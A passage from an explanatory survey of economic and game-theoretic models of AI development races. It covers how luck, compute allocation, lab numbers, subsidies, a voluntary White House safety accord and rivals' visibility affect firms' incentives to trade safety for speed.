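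If the lead is narrower, even a clause signed after capabilities are known can benefit everyone. When the lead and d are both 0.2, a pledge of about 65 percent is just enough to make the leader choose full safety, and the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87. The original conclusions about enmity and the number of firms still hold, since the clause changes only how much the firms compete for.

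### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the three information cases but drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their players are two states. The first state's chance of winning follows the logistic contest success function:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The parameter m is decisiveness. With m = 6, a state whose score is higher by 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, and with m = 20 it wins 88 percent of the time. As m goes to infinity, the model becomes the original one. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the public-information game has only one equilibrium at any finite m, and that this equilibrium approaches Δ/e as luck disappears. Adding even a little luck therefore eliminates the riskier equilibria of the original.

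Luck matters most when states have equal capabilities. Cutting safety by a small amount ε then raises a state's chance of winning by only mε/4, and balancing this gain against the added danger gives a safety level of 2/(me), where e is enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, the states choose a safety level of 0.22 if m is 10 and 0.44 if m is 5, whereas they choose zero in the original model.

Luck can also reverse the result about information. With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. As luck becomes more important, states that know they are evenly matched quickly regain their caution, while a weak state that cannot see its rival's capability changes its behaviour more slowly. The threshold of 6 applies only to this example, in which the two risks are nearly equal even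 without luck, at about 49.5 percent each under the original formulas.

Other original results still hold. A state that does not know its own capability is never more dangerous than one that does, and higher enmity never makes states more careful. Races are also generally riskier when small leads count for more. A developer may therefore be more tempted to cut corners when everyone agrees on how to build the technology than when the field is still searching for a method.

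Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the danger, as they would if both states tested hazardous systems. States then become less careful, because each state's caution slows only itself while some of the benefit goes to its rival. For example, suppose neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, µ = 1, enmity is 0.9 and luck plays no part. The states choose a safety level of 0.56 if only the winner's precautions count. If both states' precautions count equally, they choose 0.31, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 44 to 69 percent.

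Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of the danger of private information. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the United States discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Their example of public information is the space race, in which the launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was narrowly behind and prompted it to speed up. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because they are mainly evidence of how fast the states built and provide little evidence of how much safety they gave up.

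### Learning while waiting

In the original model, a wider lead always makes the winner safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a wider lead can make the winner less safe when states can wait until they understand a technology better.

Each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its current level. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a catastrophe. A state at level 2 can deploy the level 1 version more safely than a state at level 1 can, and a state at level 3 can deploy without danger. The payoffs are those of the original model minus 1, so winning is worth 0, losing −e and a catastrophe −1. The states see each other's knowledge levels, and their strategies depend only on those levels.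 When the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues focus on the safest.

A simplified example shows why a follower might gamble. Suppose the leader will win unless the follower acts, and the follower gets one chance to deploy its level 1 version. Deploying has a 20 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 70 percent chance of achieving nothing. If e is 0.5, waiting is worth −0.5 and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.45, so the follower deploys. If e is 0.3, waiting is worth −0.3 and deploying is worth −0.31, so it waits. In general, the follower deploys if e multiplied by the chance that deploying ends the race, through either a win or a catastrophe (30 percent here), exceeds the chance of catastrophe.

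If this follower caught up, it could deploy an equally powerful version with less danger, and waiting would give it a better chance of winning. A level race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader when enmity is high and the follower is reasonably capable. The leader may increase the danger by deploying early to finish the race before the follower causes a catastrophe. When enmity is lower or the follower is less capable, the follower waits unless it catches up, and the original conclusion that close races are more dangerous holds again.

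Improving safety can also increase the risk of catastrophe. In the 2013 model, the risk never rises when precautions slow teams down less relative to the differences in their capability. But Stafford and colleagues give an example in which safety research does raise it, with an enmity of 0.3 and one state starting ahead. When deploying the most powerful available version carries a risk of more than about 20 percent, both states hold back at first, and if the follower catches up they deploy only a weaker, safer version. If research reduces that risk to just under 17 percent, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage, and the overall chance of catastrophe rises. Further improvements then reduce it, because the states are already deploying their most powerful versions and each deployment becomes safer.

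Higher enmity never lowers overall risk in this model either, but it makes safety research more likely to help, since hostile states are more likely to be deploying their most powerful version already. Stafford and colleagues suggest that when states are still holding that version back, safety researchers might do better to share their results only once they can make a powerful technology much safer, or to work on a weaker version that states could use instead.

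## Dividing compute between speed and safety

In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, safety lowers a team's score. Safety also takes resources, because a chip that runs safety experiments cannot train a stronger system at the same time. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Speed raises a firm's chance of finishing first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

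### More firms sharing the same resources

Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases total spending on speed. It also raises the conditional risk, the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe once some firm achieves it.

Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of total speed, total speed is 30 units, and only the winner's precautions matter. With two equal firms, one more unit of speed raises a firm's chance of winning from 50 to about 52 percent, and its safety spending matters half the time, when it wins. With ten equal firms, the same unit raises the chance from 10 to about 13 percent, but safety spending matters only one time in ten. Each firm therefore gains more from speed and less from safety with ten firms than with two, so it moves resources towards speed. Adding teams usually raised the risk in the 2013 model too, though those teams were not dividing up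 a common pool.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Suppose the winner's payoff is 10 if all goes well and every firm's payoff is −60 in a catastrophe. With few firms and a 5 percent risk, winning is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5 and losing is worth −3. With many firms and a 20 percent risk, winning is worth −4 and losing −12. In the second case, every firm would prefer that nobody achieved AGI. But winning is still 8 better than losing, compared with 9.5 in the first case, so the incentive to race has hardly weakened. This would explain why some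 company heads warn about AI and call for regulation while investing billions in it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since common limits relieve the pressure to give up safety.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers conditional risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. A likely reason is that extra resources bring the end of the race closer for everyone, which changes the value of still being in the race. That value also drove Lee and Wilde's result on patents. If firms expect to gain from AGI on average, staying in the race becomes more valuable, and they can spare some of the new resources for safety. If they expect to lose from it, staying in becomes worse, which makes finishing first more attractive.

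A limit on compute could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. In the model, a cautious public AI project would also help, because private firms would respond by becoming more careful.

### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

Developers can usually buy more compute if they are willing to pay for it, so governments and cloud companies can influence the race through its price. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each firm choose how much compute to buy and how to divide it. If a firm uses X_p for performance and X_s for safety, its performance p and its odds of safety s are

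p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α / p^θ

An s of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance that the firm doesn't cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the firm's safety work and performance work are, respectively, while α and β measure how quickly each improves with compute. The number θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance rises. It can be negative, for instance if customers refuse to buy self-driving cars unless they are both capable and safe.

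A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, any firm can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. If a disaster happens, no firm gets the prize and every firm loses d.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a firm quadruples the compute it uses for performance and for safety. Its performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would double the odds of safety, but the higher performance divides them by 2^θ. Odds of 4 to 1 therefore fall to 2 to 1 if θ is 2, but rise to about 5.7 to 1 if θ is 0.5.

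Firms also split their compute differently when its price changes, but the condition stays the same. Among identical firms, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. Little evidence shows which case applies to AI. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, but the experiment tested chatbots from 2022, not systems that could cause a disaster.

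A large enough subsidy for a single firm can make the race as safe as a government wants, because once rivals can hardly compete, the firm no longer needs to put its cheap compute into performance. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety, because rivals can still compete. Even the large subsidy works only if the size of the prize is fixed. A firm that also valued performance for its own sake would keep improving it after its rivals had fallen behind.

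The effect of a moderate subsidy depends on which firm receives it. Jensen and colleagues model two firms, one twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and give one of them compute at half price. If θ is fairly high, helping the stronger firm is better than helping the weaker one, because a wider lead reduces the pressure on the stronger firm to cut safety. At the highest values of θ, subsidising neither firm is better still. If θ is low and any firm can cause a disaster, helping the weaker firm is better than helping the stronger one, because both were willing to invest in safety and a wider gap pushes the weaker firm to invest less in it.

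The effect of subsidising the more safety-conscious firm depends on why it is cautious. If it believes that safety is very hard to achieve while its rival believes it is trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the cautious firm. If their beliefs are closer, subsidising the cautious firm can do more harm than subsidising its rival. If the firm is cautious because it would suffer more from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the reckless firm, because that firm races less hard once it has an advantage and the cautious firm does not cut safety much to catch up.

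Jensen and colleagues reached these results by solving the game for many parameter values, but did not prove them in general. They also assume that a firm can use subsidised compute for anything. They do not model a contract that offers a discount in return for a promised level of safety, which they leave for later work.

### From compute to catastrophe

In both models, each firm divides its resources once, and the race then ends. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the race month by month in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, though each lab still chooses its research share only once. The race runs from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Over this takeoff period, capability F rises from 0 to 1.

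Each lab's compute K doubles every six months whatever the lab does. The lab puts a share x of it into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and the rest serves customers. Capability grows at the rate

F′ = φ(F) × √(x × K)

so four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. Research productivity φ is ten times as high at the end of the period as at the start, because better AI helps with AI research. At a research share of 50 percent, the whole takeoff period lasts 18 months. The first half of the capability range takes about 15 of those months, and the second half takes only 3.

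Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which grows by 0.086 a month and reduces the danger at every later level of capability. The hazard rate of catastrophe is

[h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

The h term is the danger of having a system of a given capability, and a lab faces it for as long as it stays at that level. The k term is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how much capability increases. A year of safety research multiplies both by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. Slowing down therefore gives a lab more safety knowledge at each level but also exposes it to the h danger for longer.

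Adding up the hazard rate over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this probability at 75 percent for full-speed development, so H is 1.39. The 75 percent figure, the 18 months and the number of labs are judgements that define a scenario, and they come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range, which at full speed is the last three months.

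With these values, the length T of the takeoff period in months satisfies

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 / x)

Halving the share of compute spent on research from 50 to 25 percent extends the period only from 18 to 22 months, because the slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each later level. To extend the period to 69 months, a lab has to cut its research share to 0.06 percent. Compute grows about 2,900-fold over those months, so by the end even 0.06 percent is more research compute than 50 percent was at the beginning.

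### Why three labs race

If the labs all survive, each keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π. In the baseline, Π is three times B, so the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. A lab's payoff is

e^(−average H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Π × p)

The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, with H averaged over the labs. The second discounts the payoff at r = 0.25 percent a month. The lab's chance p of winning the prize follows the logistic contest success function, applied to arrival dates. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would have a 55 percent chance of winning.

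Gan finds how fast the labs go by calculating the value of a month, the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. In the baseline, this value is higher when labs do more research. Labs slow down until the value of a month falls to what they would lose from the delay.

Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for all labs to maximise their joint payoff, a month of delay lowers that payoff only through discounting, by 0.25 percent. The delay does not affect who wins, because every lab arrives later by the same amount.

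A lab choosing for itself also becomes less likely to win if it delays. With three evenly matched labs, a month's delay lowers its chance of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its payoff by 2.5 percent and brings its total loss to 2.75 percent. In return, the lab gets only a third of the value of a month, because the delay makes only its own frontier safer and that frontier carries a third of the industry's hazard. The value of a month must therefore reach 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percent, before the lab will accept the delay. Gan uses the term hazard externality for the part of the danger that each lab ignores because it falls on the others.

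The next table removes the contest and the externality one at a time. The length of the takeoff period in the second row comes from the formula above.

| | Value of a month at which labs stop slowing | Research share | Takeoff period, months | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
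| No reward for arriving early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. The share of this reduction due to ending the contest depends on whether the contest ends before or after the labs take full account of the hazard they add. Ending the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction. If the labs first take full account of the hazard, the risk falls to 33 percent, and ending the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total. The order matters because ignoring the hazard multiplies the effect of the contest. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard acts as if every private gain from speed, including the gain from the contest, were three times as large.

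The contest also matters less when the danger is lower. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| Contest's share of the reduction | Full-speed risk 75% | Full-speed risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The hazard externality accounts for the rest of the reduction, on average 35 percent of the total in the first case and 56 percent in the second. At the lower risk, the common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 25 to 3.8 percent.

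Governments might not tolerate a delay of more than four years. If a common rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the labs devote 7.7 percent of their compute to safety research, the takeoff period lasts 30 months, and the risk is still 47 percent.

### Adding labs and sharing findings

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own compute, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model divide a fixed pool. Adding labs still makes each one race harder, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the hazard. When the number of labs rises from two to four, the share of compute each uses for research rises from 11 percent to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 53 percent to 81 percent.

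These numbers assume that total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds as much hazard as each existing one, labs may respond to a fourth rival by doing less research. Total risk still rises with every lab from one to five in the cases Gan calculated.

In its ideal form, open publication removes both reasons for racing. Every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all of them work from one shared frontier. A lab that does more research then moves its rivals forward as much as itself and gains nothing in the contest. Its research also raises the hazard for every lab. With three labs, each lab's work has a third of the effect on both the arrival date and the total hazard, so the lab weighs the two exactly as the common rule does. Average research falls to 0.06 percent without any agreement.

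Announcing how capable one's systems are could make the race in the 2013 model more dangerous. Publishing findings is different because it lets rivals catch up as well as learn where they stand.

Open publication would do less in practice than in the model, because a lab that publishes late keeps its head start until then, and a lab that keeps some research private can still get ahead. A lab that wanted to win would have good reason to do either, so open publication would also need enforcement. The model also leaves out foreign labs, which could use the published findings.

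### When only one lab slows down

If one of the three labs alone adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the lab instead commits to a 10 percent research share, the risk is 68 percent.

Under the payoff formula, the labs are in much the same position as players in a prisoner's dilemma, and none would volunteer to slow down. If all three race, each expects a payoff of about 0.48B. If one lab alone cuts research to 0.06 percent of its compute, it arrives about four years after its rivals and has only about a 1 percent chance of the prize. Its payoff falls to about 0.38B, while each rival's rises to about 1.01B. If all three labs followed the rule, each would expect about 1.59B. But a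 lab that then went back to 50 percent research while the other two kept to the rule would expect about 2.24B, and would raise the risk of catastrophe to about 40 percent.

According to UChicago Harris, the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues shows that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up. Restraint by one lab raises its rivals' chances of winning, which encourages each rival to slow down because it has more to lose in a catastrophe and less need of a further gain. But while a rival's chance of winning is below one half, the restraint also increases how much an extra month of head start adds to that chance, which encourages the rival to speed up. With three labs and a small restraint, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than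 3B and speed up if it is worth less. The baseline prize is exactly 3B, so rivals do not react to a small restraint and react only moderately to a large one.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) stresses that the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

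The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speed as before. It could still reduce the risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, however, racing labs would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which is all the compute they had left. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if the labs also followed a common rule on research.

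Audits might instead make the existing safety work more productive. If labs learned 25 percent more from it and kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But they would raise their research share to 61 percent, and the risk would be 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tried, labs lost between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain by going faster. The risk still fell overall, whereas in the example of Stafford and colleagues, better safety research raised it.

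The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from how the model represents the accord. Gan assumes that audits affect only safety effort, so they cannot slow the labs down. An auditor with the power to delay a dangerous release would also affect speed, and a law based on the accord could grant that power. A law that only made the four layers of oversight compulsory would still let each lab choose its own speed.

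A common rule under which competitors agree to develop more slowly could conflict with competition law. The accord largely avoids this problem, though its signatories' regular meetings on safety standards may also raise antitrust concerns. Gan suggests that regulators could treat agreements on research pace and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but the model has no prices, so it cannot be used to show that an exemption would be harmless.

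### How much depends on the calibration

Gan assumes that racing labs have a research share of 50 percent and chooses the contest sensitivity κ that makes this an equilibrium, rather than estimating κ from how AI markets behave. At that share, the value of a month is 8.3 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 percent, so the contest must account for the remaining 7.5 percent. Gan acknowledges that the assumed share largely determines this split. If labs raced for a reason that the model omits, the method would attribute its effect to the contest too.

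For instance, labs may think the danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent, the value of a month at 50 percent research would be 0.63 percent, which is less than 0.75, so labs would do more than 50 percent research even without a contest. No value of κ fits if the risk is below about 11.8 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, though the questions are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff, for which the probability should be higher. The labs' behaviour also depends on their own beliefs, and they may be more optimistic than the forecasters who supplied the 75 percent.

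The results depend heavily on κ. If κ is half as large, the labs spend 8 percent of their compute on research, the takeoff period lasts 29 months and the risk is 49 percent. If κ is twice as large, they spend 95 percent on research and the risk is 81 percent. Korinek and Vipra found quick turnover among leading developers, which makes the smaller value at least plausible, since a head start is worth less if rivals can soon catch up. But a lead gained during takeoff, when AI is speeding up research, might last longer than one gained in 2024.

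No value of κ fits a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months either. The next table shows the results if Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it.

| Full-speed takeoff, months | κ that gives 50% research | Research share if κ = 0.075 | Racing risk if κ = 0.075 | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | 95% | 77% | 9.8% |
| 12 | None | 95% | 79% | 7.9% |
| 18 | 0.075 | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
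| 24 | 0.085 | 37% | 70% | 4.8% |
| 36 | 0.096 | 33% | 66% | 3.8% |

The fit fails because a short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so another month of delay adds more exposure while the gain from extra safety knowledge barely changes. With an 18-month takeoff, the extra knowledge reduces the hazard by 10.8 percent and the extra exposure raises it by 2.6 percent. With a 9-month takeoff, the figures are 11.0 and 6.4 percent. In the shorter case, the value of a month also peaks at 16 percent research and then declines. A lab whose rivals did 50 percent research would therefore do better by going either much slower or as fast as possible. The κ that seems to fit identifies the lab's worst choice instead of its best.

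This failure is hard to dismiss as an extreme case, because the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months. The assumption that labs would settle at 50 percent fails, but this does not mean that a short takeoff would end the race. With κ held at 0.075, the labs race at the maximum share, and removing the contest first still closes more than 90 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule.

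All the benefits of slowing down come from safety knowledge. Gan sets the rate of learning by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If labs learned nothing while they waited, a delay would only prolong their exposure, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. If they learned at three quarters of the baseline rate, racing labs would devote 95 percent of their compute to research and face an 89 percent risk. The optimal delay therefore depends on how useful safety research is for systems that do not exist yet, which nobody has measured.

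The 69-month figure also depends on compute doubling on schedule while almost all of it serves customers. Labs might not pay for a 2,900-fold expansion if their systems were improving so slowly. If compute grew more slowly, they could devote a larger share of it to research and still achieve the same delay. The common rule is also not the best outcome for society, because it is based only on the labs' payoffs and leaves out what customers lose by waiting and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe.

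Finally, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period. A lab would do better to wait early, when its systems are not very dangerous, and use the accumulated knowledge later. In Gan's calibration, a 12-month pause at the start adds only about 0.02 to the cumulative hazard and cuts the hazard after the pause by almost two thirds. The resulting risk is 40 percent, compared with 47 percent for the best constant share with the same delay. However, the pause calculation also assumes that compute stops growing for those 12 months. A fixed share also prevents a lab from reacting to its rivals. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react, and they may slow down together.

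## When two rival firms slow down without an enforcer

Fudenberg and Koh's two 2026 papers model a pair of firms that can watch each other and react, unlike the labs in Gan's model. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* a firm can change its speed at any time. Neither model has a regulator, a contract or a fine, so a firm slows down only if that raises its own expected profit.

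### Stopping for good

Both firms in *Racing to Ruin* start with equal capability and advance at full speed until they stop. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate of catastrophe, λ, depends on the frontier and drops to zero once both firms have stopped.

Suppose one firm has already stopped. If the other stops too, it keeps its current yearly profit π for ever, which is worth π/r. If it continues for a short time dt, the value of that stream grows by a proportion G × dt, where G is the proportional gain in profit from further scaling. But with probability λ × dt a catastrophe destroys the whole stream. The net gain from continuing is

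(π / r) × (G − λ) × dt

so the firm should stop when the hazard rate reaches G. The discount rate does not affect this stopping point, because it changes the value of the gain and of the loss by the same proportion.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm earns a logistic share of a prize that grows with its own capability. When the firms are level, G is 0.8 a year, of which 0.3 comes from the growing prize and 0.5 from taking market share. The hazard rate λ is 0.2 × e^(0.4t) after t years, so it reaches G at about 3.5 years. The table compares this stopping point with two others.

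| | Frontier stops after | Chance of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best date for both firms to stop together | 1.0 years | 22% |
| Best date for a firm whose rival never advanced | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Date at which a level firm stops if its rival has stopped | 3.5 years | 78% |

The firms would prefer to stop together after one year because neither gains market share when both advance equally, so their only benefit from continuing is the 0.3 from the growing prize. But if one firm stopped at that point, the other would continue alone until about 2.3 years and keep the larger share. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, the final frontier is between 1.9 and 3.5 years. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh construct, both firms stop at 3.5 years.

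The firms go no further than 3.5 years because each can see the other stop. At that point, a firm whose rival has just stopped gains nothing by continuing, so it stops too. The first to stop therefore ends the danger immediately without losing market share. Visible stopping solves the coordination problem at this point, but it does not remove the rivalry that brought the firms there. The chance of catastrophe is 78 percent even though both firms are fully rational and have perfect information.

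### When news of a stop arrives late

A firm that stops unnoticed falls behind while its rival keeps the danger alive. To isolate this problem, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler profit function,

profit = e^(a × own capability − b × rival's capability)

where a is the gain from a firm's own capability and b the loss from its rival's. They set a at 0.5, b at 0.25, the discount rate at 0.1 and the hazard rate at a constant 1. Since the hazard rate exceeds a, firms that could see each other would stop at once.

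If both firms stop, each unit of current profit is worth 1/0.1 = 10. If both race forever, profit grows at a − b until a catastrophe, and each unit is worth 1 / (0.1 + 1 − 0.25), or 1.18. If one firm stops and its rival never notices, each unit of the stopping firm's profit is worth only 1 / (0.1 + 1 + 0.25), or 0.74.

Now let the rival notice at a rate of ω a year, so that the average delay is 1/ω. Stopping first beats racing for ever if ω is above

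ra / (λ − a + b) = 1/15

If news arrives at a rate below the threshold, racing until catastrophe is an equilibrium, although there may also be equilibria in which both firms stop. At a higher rate, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. At the threshold, news takes 15 years to arrive on average, which is surprisingly long for firms that expect a catastrophe after about one year of racing. Stopping first is still worthwhile because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race that even a small chance of the news arriving in time justifies it.

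Above the threshold, each firm would still rather stop second and gain a little extra capability, so the two enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop. The wait is short when each firm learns quickly that its rival has stopped, because a shorter delay reduces the extra profit from stopping second but not the loss from both continuing. On average, the frontier overshoots the point where the firms would have stopped under perfect visibility by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

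### Doubting that the rival will ever stop

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be "crazy", meaning that it never stops. A firm that stops against such a rival gets 0.74 instead of 1.18, a loss of 0.44. If the odds that the rival is rational are 0.09, or about an 8 percent chance, stopping is worthwhile only if it gains the firm at least 0.44/0.09 = 4.8 against a rational rival.

The two firms can stop together at an expected date, or one can stop first and hope that its rival follows when it finds out. If they plan to stop together, each is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other stopped. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, but it also reduces the disadvantage of waiting for confirmation.

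| Average detection delay | Gain from stopping together instead of waiting for confirmation | Gain from stopping first instead of racing | Result if the required gain is 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 5.6 | 1.2 | Stopping together and racing for ever are both equilibria |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 3.5 | Firms race for ever in every equilibrium |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 5.1 | Racing for ever with certainty is no longer an equilibrium |

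Cutting the delay from 3.3 years to one year therefore eliminates the cooperative equilibrium. If its rival is rational, a firm that waits for confirmation now gives up 3.1 instead of 5.6, and 3.1 is too little to justify the risk of stopping when the rival is crazy. At these odds, cooperation fails once the detection rate exceeds 0.43 a year, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only above 1.79 a year.

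Even then, the improvement may be small. For the last row, Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper bound of about 90 percent on the probability that two rational firms race for ever. If each firm thought its rival equally likely to be rational or crazy, the bound would be below 1 percent. Better monitoring cannot fully replace trust, because even with instant detection, firms race for ever in every equilibrium if they give their rivals less than about a 5 percent chance of being rational.

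### Setting a speed

The stopping rule changes if a system remains dangerous after development ends. Stopping then only prevents the hazard rate from rising further, and the rule becomes G ≤ λ′ / (r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rate rises. In the market-share example, the right side never exceeds 0.4, so level firms with a gain of 0.8 would never stop. A constant danger, however severe, would not restrain them. Raising the whole hazard curve would prolong the race, because firms would have less expected future value to lose from a further increase in risk.

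In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, danger persists, but safety can catch up with it. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, while each firm chooses a speed from 0 to 1. The hazard rate is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, the rate is positive and may increase with the distance between the two. The profit function is the same as before, with a greater than b, so both firms profit from equal advances.

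Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. If they pace at speed g, their profit grows at g(a − b) and there is no danger, so each unit of current profit is worth

P = 1 / (r − g(a − b))

If both race, profit grows faster, at a − b, but the hazard rate may rise as they leave safety behind. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that changing danger with the effective hazard h, the constant hazard rate that would give racing the same value:

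R = 1 / (r − (a − b) + h)

In the main example, a is 2, b is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5. Pacing is then worth 1/2.5 = 0.4. With an effective hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345. The model has no fixed unit of time, so the discount rate of 3 should not be read as annual. If it represents 10 percent a year, one unit is 30 years and the effective hazard is 3 percent a year.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b), a cutoff of 0.5 in the example. Below this cutoff, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, whatever threats the firms make. Because its rival can never get ahead of it, either firm could race from the threshold and be sure of at least R, which is more than it would get from pacing.

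Racing remains an equilibrium up to a higher cutoff. If a leader at the threshold faces a rival that always races, pacing slows the leader's capability growth by 1 − g and so reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)a. In return, the leader avoids the effective hazard for as long as it stays in front at the safe speed. It therefore keeps racing if h ≤ (1 − g)a. In the example, this cutoff is 1.

| Effective hazard | Permanent joint pacing | Both firms always racing |
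|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 1 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |

The cutoffs differ by (1 − g)b, the benefit a firm gets when its rival slows down too. This is why both outcomes are possible at a hazard of 0.9. The firms are in a dynamic version of the assurance game, where each wants to slow down if the other will. Stronger rivalry widens the range in which the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If b rose from 1 to 1.5, pacing would be possible at hazards as low as 0.25, but racing would still be an equilibrium up to 1.

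Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, to 0.1 and 0.2 at g = 0.9. But it does not always eliminate the racing equilibrium, because it also keeps racing firms closer to safety. If the hazard rate starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even as g approaches 1.

### A slowdown that nobody joins

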